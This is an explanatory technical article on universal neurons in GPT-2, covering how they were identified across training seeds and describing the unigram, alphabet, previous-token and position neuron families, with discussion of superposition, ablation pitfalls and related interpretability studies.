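# Families of universal neurons in GPT-2: unigram, alphabet, previous-token, position, syntax and semantic neurons

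## How the universal neurons were found and sorted into families

Universal neurons are individual units in a neural network that respond to the same inputs across copies of the network that differ only in the random numbers from which training began. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that 1 to 5% of neurons are universal in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. These neurons usually had a recognizable function. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another when the text is medical. Gurnee and colleagues grouped many of them into families according to whether they respond to a particular token, a letter, the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic.

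If training keeps producing the same parts in different models, researchers could describe each part once and recognise it elsewhere. Detailed work on one model would have little value if every model turned out different inside.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its task is to assign each one a probability of coming next.

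GPT-2 computes in a sequence of layers, numbered from 0, with 12 in GPT-2 small and 24 in GPT-2 medium. For every token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, or embeddings, one for the token and one for its position, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The neurons are in the MLP, with 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in GPT-2 medium.

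A neuron computes a single number for each token, its activation:

$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{\,j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}^{\,j}), \qquad \sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the token's residual stream vector after normalisation, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{\,j}$ is the neuron's learned vector of input weights, and $b_{\text{in}}^{\,j}$ is a learned constant. The product is large when $\mathbf{x}$ points the same way as the weights. The function $\sigma$, called GELU, multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves strongly negative ones close to zero, so 5 stays about 5 and −3 becomes about −0.004. The activation then scales a second learned vector, the neuron's output weights, and the model adds the result to the residual stream.

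A feature, as researchers use the term, is a property of the input that most people would recognise. A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in the smallest model in Pythia, a suite of open language models by the research group EleutherAI. The neuron fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases.

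The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons can spread each feature over several neurons and have features share neurons. The same 2023 study gives an example of three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other things, some of them more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

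The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways in which a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it has several meanings, without superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In Cammarata's view, most apparent mixtures grew out of a single meaning. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" early in training came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can also depend on what one considers a single concept.

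### The search

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, from a Stanford replication of the original models. The copies differ only in seed, the random starting point of training. The researchers treated this as the smallest change one can make to a model, so the similarity between copies should be a rough upper limit for models that differ in size, data or design.

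They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied public text collection, through the models. Then they took each neuron $i$ in model a and compared it with every neuron $j$ in each other model $m$, using the Pearson correlation of the two lists of activations:

$$r(i,j) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(A_i, B_j)}{\operatorname{sd}(A_i)\,\operatorname{sd}(B_j)}$$

where $A_i$ lists the activations of neuron $i$ on all the tokens and $B_j$ those of neuron $j$ in the other model. The covariance, cov, is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their own means, and sd is the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall in perfect step; 0 means no linear relation. Two GPT-2 medium models have about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons between them. Storing the activations would have taken 36 petabytes, so Gurnee and colleagues kept running sums and computed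 the correlations at the end.

For each neuron only the best match in each other model counts. But a best match out of 98,304 candidates will look respectable by luck alone, so the search needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer. Every unit in the rotated layer is a random blend of the real neurons, while the layer as a whole carries much the same information. If neuron $i$ matches a blend as well as it matches any real neuron, there is nothing special about the real neuron. The excess correlation is the gap between the two, averaged over the other models:

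$$\text{excess}(i) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m = b,c,d,e}\bigl(\text{best}_m(i) - \text{blend}_m(i)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{best}_m(i)$ is the highest correlation of neuron $i$ with any real neuron of model $m$, and $\text{blend}_m(i)$ is its highest correlation with any of that model's blended units. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have best matches of 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.71 in models b to e, which average 0.76. If its best matches among the blended units average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.56. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal when its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this neuron qualifies.

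Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, which is 1.27%, although the paper prints 1.23%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, at 1.26%, but much higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. That is about 1,530 neurons, more than in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality may decline as models grow, but leave the question open. Size can't fully explain the differences, since Pythia-160M has exactly as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small. The two models differ in their training data, how they encode position and some training settings, any of which might matter.

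Gurnee and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.5 and say that no principled threshold exists. The "1 to 5%" figure depends on this choice as much as on GPT-2 itself. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on five GPT-2 small models at several points in training. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the 4.16%, because they scored each pair of models separately and used 5 million tokens.

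Two further results depend less on the threshold. First, a neuron with a good match in one model tends to have a good match in all of them. The gap between its best and worst model averages 0.049 over all neurons in GPT-2 medium and 0.105 over the universal ones. Second, best matches tend to lie at similar depth, so a neuron in an early layer of model a usually has its counterpart in an early layer of model b. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern depth specialisation, and it is why it makes sense to ask which layers a family is in.

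### Why universal neurons might have one meaning

Before looking at any universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues expected them to be monosemantic. They give two arguments for this expectation in an appendix to the journal version.

In toy networks that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 to study superposition, the features that mattered most for performance each had a dedicated neuron, while less important features shared neurons. The same features should matter most in models trained on the same data. If dedicated neurons mainly represent those features, then the neurons that recur across models should be the dedicated ones.

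The other is about probability. Suppose a model has 10,000 features to represent (an invented number) and each neuron picks up features at random. Another model's 98,304 neurons will almost certainly include one for any given feature. The chance that they include an exact counterpart to a neuron combining two given features is about 1 in 500, and for three features it is below one in a million. A polysemantic neuron should therefore almost never have an exact counterpart in another model.

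Before the GELU step, the values of most non-universal neurons roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons are negative nearly all the time and occasionally very positive, which is consistent with each one detecting a single uncommon thing. A neuron that detected four uncommon things would show the same pattern, though, so the shape of the distribution doesn't establish that each neuron detects only one.

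The argument from odds also relies on a questionable assumption, that unrelated features end up on neurons more or less at random. If Cammarata is right that neurons develop new meanings from old ones, two models trained on the same data could develop the same additional meanings, and a neuron with several meanings could appear in both.

The bigger problem is that common inputs dominate the correlation between neurons. Suppose two neurons both fire on a feature covering 1% of tokens, and one also fires, just as strongly, on an unrelated phrase that makes up one token in 100,000. Their correlation is still 0.9995. If each neuron instead fires on the shared feature and on a further 0.3% of tokens, with no overlap between the two additional sets, the correlation is about 0.77. With a baseline of 0.20, the neuron still counts as universal, even though nearly a quarter of its firings are unrelated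 to its counterpart's. Gurnee and colleagues suggest something similar as one explanation for near-duplicate neurons within a single model, which may agree on common features and differ on rarer ones. The 2023 study had already identified very rare features as perhaps the hardest thing to rule out, because random samples and summary statistics will probably miss them.

A universal neuron therefore very likely has the same main function in all five models, but the search can't show whether that is its only function.

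### Putting labels on neurons

The search finds universal neurons but doesn't show what they respond to, so Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many of them by hand. They then used the patterns they saw to write several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token in the text a yes/no label. Some labels come from the vocabulary, such as whether the token is all capitals or contains a digit. Others come from spaCy, an open-source language parser that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles.

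The score for a neuron and a label is the variance reduction, the share of the neuron's variation in activation that the label accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the activations, $\mathbf{y}$ the labels, $\beta$ the fraction of tokens labeled "yes", and $\sigma^2$ the variance. The formula splits the tokens by label and measures how much the activations still vary within the two groups. Regression trees, a standard statistical tool, choose their splits in the same way. The score ranges from 0, when the label explains none of the variation, to 1, when it explains all of it.

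In a hypothetical example of how the score behaves, a label covers 1% of tokens, and the neuron's activation on all other tokens averages about 0 with a variance of 0.04.

- If it fires at exactly 5 on every labelled token, the variance left inside the piles is 0.99 × 0.04, or about 0.040. The total variance is about 0.287. The score is 0.86.
- If it fires at 5 on half of the labelled tokens and stays at 0 on the rest, the piles keep a variance of about 0.102 out of a total of 0.164. The score falls to 0.38.
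- If it fires at 5 on every labelled token and on an equal number of unlabelled ones, the score is 0.46.

A low score can therefore mean that the label is either too broad or too narrow for the neuron, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Even the ideal detector scores below 1, because background noise over 99% of the text adds up. The paper's text gives no minimum score for membership in a family.

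These tests can find only properties that someone has thought to label. Position in the text is not a yes/no property, so Gurnee and colleagues used a separate measure, mutual information, to find position neurons. For topics, they resorted to labels for the source of each text and a topic model. They call the resulting taxonomy partial. They report which kind of neuron is the most common, but not what share of the 1,253 neurons belongs to any family or how many fit into none.

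The 2023 study had taken the opposite approach, sparse probing, which starts from a feature the researcher has chosen, such as "this text is in French", and looks for the neurons that carry it. The researcher collects labelled text, records the activations in one layer and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the classifier picks out the neuron that best predicts the label. With a larger $k$, it can recover a feature spread over several neurons, which a search for one-to-one matches will miss. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers).

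A probe's result depends on the dataset used to train it. If the dataset contrasts politicians with random tokens, the classifier may well pick a neuron for people in general, since random tokens rarely refer to people. Probes for two-word phrases had the same weakness. On the probing dataset, many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors of one phrase, and only a much wider sample of text showed that they were polysemantic and fired on other things too. Selecting neurons by universality requires no labels, so it can find kinds of neurons that nobody had thought to look for. People still have to guess what the neurons do afterwards, in order to name them.

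Besides sorting neurons by their input, Gurnee and colleagues sort them by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower it. Entropy neurons make the model more or less certain overall, and attention-deactivation neurons in effect switch an attention head off. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers are prediction neurons, suppression neurons, or a variant that raises the probability of one part of the vocabulary while lowering that of the other. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families besides GPT-2, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

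## Unigram and alphabet neurons

The most common universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to single tokens. A unigram neuron fires approximately if and only if the current token is a particular word or piece of a word, almost regardless of what the text is about. Gurnee and colleagues found most of them in layers 0 and 1, the model's first two layers.

### Four tokens for one word

A common word often has four tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, because tokens include capitalization and the space before a word. The tokens for "on" are "on", "On", " on" and " On", and each has its own embedding. In running text, the word normally appears as " on". The version without a space mostly appears inside longer words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, as "an" does in "Gigantism", which becomes "Gig", "an" and "tism".

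Several neurons often respond to the same string of letters. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues split each neuron's activations by whether the string was a whole word, the beginning of a longer word or a later part of one. Some sets behaved alike in all three cases, and others didn't. For example, one neuron for "on" might fire wherever those letters form a token, while another stays near zero in the middle of words.

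Word middles are easy to recognise because their tokens usually lack a leading space. Whole words and word beginnings are harder to tell apart because they can share the same token, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Its output at "an", for example, can't depend on whether "agram" follows. A neuron that separates the two groups must use the preceding text or their different mix of capitals and spaces. Some neurons that look like pure token detectors may therefore also depend slightly on context.

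### Why not leave it to the embedding?

It's odd that these neurons exist at all. GPT-2 doesn't need a neuron to know which token it is reading, because the token's embedding enters the residual stream before layer 0. And whatever a unigram neuron adds each time "on" appears, training could have stored in the embedding of "on" from the start:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{on}} + a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{e}'_{\text{on}}$$

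Here $\mathbf{e}_{\text{on}}$ is the embedding, $a$ is the neuron's activation on "on" and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ is its output weights. The result $\mathbf{e}'_{\text{on}}$ is a vector of the same dimension, so it could have been the embedding itself.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may not hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that the neurons create a higher-capacity "extended" embedding. They infer this from the neurons' existence and from the differences between near-duplicates. They didn't test it, for example by switching the neurons off and checking what information about a token the model loses.

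The idea is more plausible because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict the next token. The vector for "on" has to work both when "on" is the input and when the model scores "on" as a possible next token, and what improves one use may harm the other. A neuron in layer 0 can add information about the input without changing the vector used for prediction.

### Neurons for letters

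Alphabet neurons are a subclass of unigram neurons. Each fires most strongly on the token for a single letter, such as "b", and more weakly on tokens that begin with that letter, such as "bread". In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found alphabet neurons above the universality threshold for 18 of the 26 English letters, with several near-duplicates for some letters. The other eight letters may have alphabet neurons below the threshold.

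GPT-2 receives each token as an entry number in its vocabulary, not as a string of letters. It uses that number to look up the token's embedding, which was a list of random numbers when training began. Nothing in the input shows that "bread" and "butter" begin with the same letter, or that the token "b" is related to either.

Models learn a good deal of spelling without being given it directly. Itzhak and Levy (2021) found in *Models In a Spelling Bee* that the embeddings of the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa each contain enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly. Giving models spelling information directly barely changed how quickly they learned to predict text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds spelling information by averaging each token's embedding with a vector computed from its first 16 bytes.

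*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) argues that ordinary models learn spelling in several ways. Some letters are more common in certain parts of speech. The tokenizer also splits related strings in different ways. "Harvard" is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without it. When both versions appear in similar sentences, the model gets evidence that the single token begins like "Har".

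A token's first letter is the easiest to recover from its embedding. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained classifiers to predict each letter from the embeddings of four models with about 7 billion parameters. In three of them, accuracy was above 80% for the first letter and fell for later letters. In the fourth, Amber, accuracy was much lower even for the first letter.

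These classifiers were small neural networks, because a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum, couldn't extract the letters. A neuron in layer 0 also takes a weighted sum before applying GELU. If GPT-2's embeddings resemble those of the larger models, the first letter would be hard to detect with an alphabet neuron in layer 0 and easier with one in layer 1, because layer 0 neurons have already processed the embedding.

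Hiraoka and Inui also looked for neurons that help a model spell out a token. Neurons for the first letter were mostly in the middle layers, and those for later letters were mostly near the end of the model. These neurons help produce a letter on request, whereas an alphabet neuron responds to a token in ordinary text.

Later work on first letters is a reason to be cautious about labels such as "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, or latent, should ideally represent one feature. In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on most tokens beginning with "s" but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead and also carried the first-letter information.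 Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly.

To check that the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off the "short" latent. The model's preference for "S" fell sharply. When they removed the latent's overlap with the "starts with S" direction before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. They call this "feature absorption". Sparse autoencoder training favors using few latents at once, and since "short" always begins with "s", one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses their first-letter test to measure absorption.

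GPT-2's training doesn't include this reward, so alphabet neurons don't necessarily have the same gaps. But a neuron can fit its label on most tokens and still miss individual words, and an average over all words that begin with a letter would hide those misses. Chanin and colleagues also found separate latents for lower-case and capital "L", much like the neurons that treat the variants of "on" differently.

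### Why have near-duplicates?

The number of near-duplicates surprised Gurnee and colleagues. GPT-2 medium has 105 neurons just for the marker at the beginning of a text. One neuron with larger output weights could seemingly have the same effect as several, leaving the others free for something else. The researchers offer five possible explanations for the duplication.

Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, could lead the model to spread one function over several neurons. Replacing a neuron with two copies that each have half its output weights halves the penalty on the output weights but doubles the penalty on the input weights. The total penalty therefore falls only if the squared output weights sum to more than twice the squared input weights.

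Dropout is another possible explanation for the duplicate neurons. It sets random values to zero during training, so a model benefits from having spare copies. In GPT-2, however, dropout acts on the combined output of the MLP rather than on individual neurons, so this explanation is weaker. Some duplicates might also have been useful earlier in training and never developed a new function.

The remaining two explanations are that the neurons respond to the same common features but different rare ones, or that they all measure the same feature with separate errors, which partly cancel when the model adds their outputs. If four neurons have independent errors of the same size, averaging their outputs halves the error.

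To narrow down the explanations, Gurnee and colleagues found, for each neuron, the neuron in the same model with the most similar input weights and the one with the most similar output weights. Very few neurons were duplicates. The researchers take this as support for the rare-feature and averaging explanations, which both require neurons that usually agree but aren't identical. The weight-decay and dropout explanations would work equally well with exact copies.

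The comparison doesn't rule out leftover neurons, because an abandoned neuron could have different weights from its replacement. It also doesn't distinguish rare features from averaging. Checking where near-duplicates disagree would help, since disagreements concentrated on particular rare inputs would suggest different rare features, and scattered disagreements would suggest averaging.

Some apparent duplicates may have different functions. For example, one neuron might respond to the word "on" and another to the same letters inside longer words. Gurnee and colleagues described a similar process in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online.

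Duplication may also be fairly limited overall, since universal neurons have much more similar weights than other neurons do. GPT-2 small has more duplication than GPT-2 medium, and a larger share of its neurons are universal.

### Token detectors in OPT

Single-token neurons are not peculiar to GPT-2. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU in place of GELU, which turns every negative number into exactly zero, so each neuron is clearly either on or off. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to meet three conditions:

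- One to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
- It fires at least 95% of the time when such a token appears. Tokens that fall short drop out of its list.
- The tokens still on the list together account for at least 95% of its activations.

This definition is stricter than the one for unigram neurons, although it still allows up to 5% of a neuron's activations to come from something else. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Voita and colleagues didn't compare models with different seeds, so these detectors may or may not be universal.

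Most of the token detectors respond to variants of one word. One fires on "title" with and without a space, on "Title" and on "titles", and another fires on "he", "him" and "himself". The detectors are less concentrated at the very start of the model than GPT-2's unigram neurons, with examples in layers 1, 5 and 10. No layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000 because different layers mostly detect different tokens.

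Surprisingly, the output weights of more than 80% of these detectors point away from the tokens that trigger them. The detector for "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" as next tokens and lowers the score of "school". The residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one. Voita and colleagues conclude that OPT actively removes the current token from the stream rather than only obscuring it with later additions.

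A neuron can suppress its trigger token and still add information about it, so this suppression is compatible with the extended embedding. The "school" detector, for example, suppresses "school" and adds hints about what might follow. It is unclear whether GPT-2's unigram neurons work this way. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have output weights that point more towards their own input weights than other neurons in the same layer do. That comparison covers universal neurons of all kinds, but if it holds for unigram neurons, they may be less likely than OPT's detectors to cancel their trigger.

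### Neurons that share word pairs

The early layers also contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated triggers. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that responded to any of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose words mean something different together than apart. A neuron had to fire on the pair but not when either word was paired with another. The neurons that passed were polysemantic. On 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the "prime factors" neuron were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

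Three such neurons together can still identify "social security", although no single one can. Suppose each fires at 3 on that phrase and at up to 5 on other phrases, and no two share any other trigger. Their sum is then 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for anything else, so a later layer can pick out the phrase.

Word pairs suit this arrangement unusually well. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron, but only one pair can end at the current token, so "social security" and "prime factors" can never both be present at the same position. A pair is also either present or absent, which leaves a clear gap between a real match and a false one. By contrast, whether a text is in French depends on many small clues, and a neuron shared with other features would blur them.

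A model can have both dedicated and shared neurons because it doesn't need to treat every feature alike. Voita and colleagues argue that early layers deal mainly with simple patterns such as words, and that these are few enough for some to get their own neurons. Large models even have spare neurons. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens. But the first two layers of GPT-2 medium have only 8,192 neurons, which would cover about a sixth of the vocabulary if each detected a different token. It would make sense for frequent or important words to get dedicated neurons while rarer words and most word pairs share neurons.

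The search for universal neurons also favours dedicated ones, because it matches neurons one to one. In Pythia, neurons that share word pairs can't appear before layer 1, because the layer 0 neurons receive only the current token. GPT-2's attention heads run before the neurons in each layer, so even its layer 0 neurons can respond to earlier words.

It's hard to tell neurons in superposition from neurons with a single meaning by their weights, because both kinds need to stay off most of the time. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues treated large input weights and strongly negative biases as a sign of superposition, and found them mainly in early layers. The universal neurons in GPT-2 also have both, although they expected those neurons to have a single meaning.

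Shone and Dunlap (2026) question how much this sharing matters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron with unrelated triggers can still have a consistent effect. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

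### When universal neurons appear, and what happens without them

In the five GPT-2 small models that Nandan and colleagues studied, an average of 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training. The share rose to 5.56% at 200,000 steps and 5.71% at 300,000, so most of the growth must have happened before their earliest measurement.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer counts as universal.

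They also tested what universal neurons do for the model by ablation, setting their activations to zero. They measured the change in the model's prediction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares its predictions before and after:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the original probability of token $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. Ablating the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while ablating non-universal ones made little difference. When Nandan and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

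Nandan and colleagues describe the control group in their ablation experiment as "all non-universal neurons" and don't mention matching it in size to the universal group. At 300,000 steps, that would mean ablating about 34,800 neurons as the control for about 2,100 universal ones. Removing 94% of a model's neurons should severely damage its predictions, so a minimal effect is hard to believe. Either the control group was much smaller or something went wrong in the experiment. A fair test would ablate equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layer.

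The large effect in the first layer is consistent with unigram neurons supplying information that the rest of the model depends on. But damage there also passes through all eleven later layers, and position neurons are common in the early layers too. Nandan and colleagues didn't ablate the families separately, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from unigram neurons.

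## Previous-token and position neurons

Unigram neurons depend on the current token. Other universal neurons in GPT-2 depend on the previous token or on the current token's position in the text.

### Neurons for the previous token

Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that seemed to fire whenever the previous token contained a comma, regardless of the current token. Their unigram tests would have missed it because each label described the current token, so they reran the tests with the labels shifted by one. In "Paris, however", the label "contains a comma" now applied to " however" instead of the comma. They found many more previous-token neurons this way, most often in layers 4 to 6, and they show 25 further universal examples from GPT-2 medium.

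A shifted label can also fit a neuron that doesn't depend on the previous token. Nearly every " Kong" follows " Hong", so a unigram neuron for " Kong" would also score well on "the previous token is Hong". We could tell the two apart only with text in which " Hong" comes before some other word. Commas are less of a problem, because many different words follow them.

A neuron can't look back at the previous token by itself, since the MLP processes each token's vector separately. An attention head has to bring the information over first. In "Paris, however", that would take four steps:

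1. At the comma, the residual stream holds the comma's embedding and whatever earlier layers have added to it.
2. At " however", an attention head scores every position up to that point. GPT-2's position embeddings make it possible for the head to give the position just before by far the highest score.
3. The head copies information from the comma's vector and adds it to the residual stream at " however".
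4. A neuron in the same layer or a later one takes its weighted sum of that stream. If its input weights line up with the copied information, it fires.

In symbols, the output of the head at position $t$ is

$$\mathbf{o}_t = W_O\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_V\,\mathbf{x}_s \;\approx\; W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_{t-1}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the normalised residual stream vector at position $s$, and $A_{t,s}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. The approximation holds when nearly all the attention goes to position $t-1$.

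This account follows from GPT-2's architecture, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't trace which heads supply their previous-token neurons. Heads that attend to the previous token are well known, and *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) examines how they work in models with a different position encoding. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives evidence from GPT-2 small that neurons use information gathered by attention heads. It reports that some first-layer heads produce something close to a weighted sum of the surrounding text, which later neurons use to detect the text's general character. One such neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

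Layer 0 also has attention heads, so previous-token neurons could appear there. They may appear later because the heads copy more than the raw embedding. Unigram neurons in layers 0 and 1 could first add information at the comma, and a head in a later layer could then copy the result to the next token. The order of the layers is consistent with this explanation, but it would fit others equally well.

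### Why ablation can mislead

Gurnee and colleagues took the previous-token neurons as a warning about ablation. A model can have several ways to get the same information, so switching off a neuron may barely change the output even if the neuron matters. Such a small change is usually taken to mean that the neuron doesn't matter much.

For example, later layers can get the information that the previous token was a comma in three ways. They can read the head's output, which stays in the residual stream after the neuron has read it, use the neuron's output, or look back at the comma with their own attention heads. Suppose a later neuron needs a total input of at least 2 to fire, and each route supplies 2. Removing any one route leaves 4, so the neuron still fires. A researcher who tested the routes one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although removing all three would switch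 the neuron off.

Ablation can also make a neuron look more important than it is. In the journal version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues note that some neurons consistently cancel each other out. If one neuron adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3, the pair has no effect on that score, but switching off only the first neuron lowers it by 3.

Ablating similar neurons together helps with the first problem. Nandan and colleagues switched off all the universal neurons in a layer at once, which removes any near-duplicates that also count as universal. The other routes remain, including the attention heads. Nandan and colleagues suggest ablating whole families as a next step.

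Path ablation is a more precise method. It removes a neuron's contribution from the input of one later component and leaves it in place everywhere else. Gurnee and colleagues used it to show that a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium affects how much one head in layer 5 attends to the start of the text. Researchers could use the same method to find where the comma neuron gets its information, by removing one head's output from the neuron's input and checking whether the neuron still fires after commas.

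### Neurons for the position in the text

Position neurons respond to a token's absolute position, the number of tokens before it, and hardly at all to the text's content. Gurnee and colleagues found them concentrated in layers 0 to 2, with a variety of activation patterns. The post *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* describes some of them as sinusoidal because their activation rises and falls in waves along the text.

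Gurnee and colleagues' gallery of 20 further position neurons comes from GPT-2 small, whereas their galleries for the other families show GPT-2 medium. This makes the layers harder to compare, because layers 0 to 2 are the first quarter of GPT-2 small but only the first eighth of GPT-2 medium. They don't specify which model they mean by layers 0 to 2. Their search for universal neurons used texts of 512 tokens, half of what GPT-2 can process at once, so it couldn't show whether neurons behave similarly across models in the second half of a full-length text.

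Position neurons seem unnecessary for the same reason as unigram neurons. GPT-2 has a learned embedding for each of its 1,024 positions, which could have included whatever a pure position neuron adds. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the embedding would also be more reliable, because it is identical in every text while the neuron's activation varies a little.

Position neurons are arguably the harder of the two families to explain. GPT-2 reuses its token embeddings to predict the next token, but not its position embeddings. One possible reason for position neurons is that the attention heads in layer 0 also read the position embeddings, so changing an embedding would change what those heads attend to. A layer 0 neuron avoids this because it adds its output after the heads have run. Another possible reason is that training adjusts the embedding of position 900 only through what happens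 at position 900, whereas it adjusts a neuron's weights using every position. Neither idea has direct evidence yet.

### Measuring how much a neuron depends on position

Gurnee and colleagues took their measure for position neurons from Voita and colleagues, who became interested in position after noticing neurons in OPT that fired only at the first few positions of a text. The measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is on.

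$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\ln\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions (2,048 in OPT), $f_t$ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is on at position $t$, and $f$ is the fraction of the time it is on overall. Voita and colleagues used only full-length texts, so every position is equally common and gets the same weight, $1/T$. If the neuron is on equally often at every position, every $f_t$ equals $f$, so both logarithms and the score are zero. The texts came from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, because a neuron that tracks position should behave similarly in all three.

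A neuron that is always on in the first half of each text and always off in the second has the highest possible score, 0.69. It is on half the time overall, so each position contributes $\ln 2$. A neuron that fires 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second scores $0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8$, or about 0.02.

Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05, a fairly low threshold. A neuron that fires 66% of the time in one half of the positions and 34% in the other would pass, even though the text still largely determines when it fires. Yet the threshold also excludes some perfect position detectors, and could easily exclude the neurons that prompted the search. A neuron that fires at exactly the first ten positions scores only 0.03, because it is off almost all the time and knowing the position removes little uncertainty about whether it fires.

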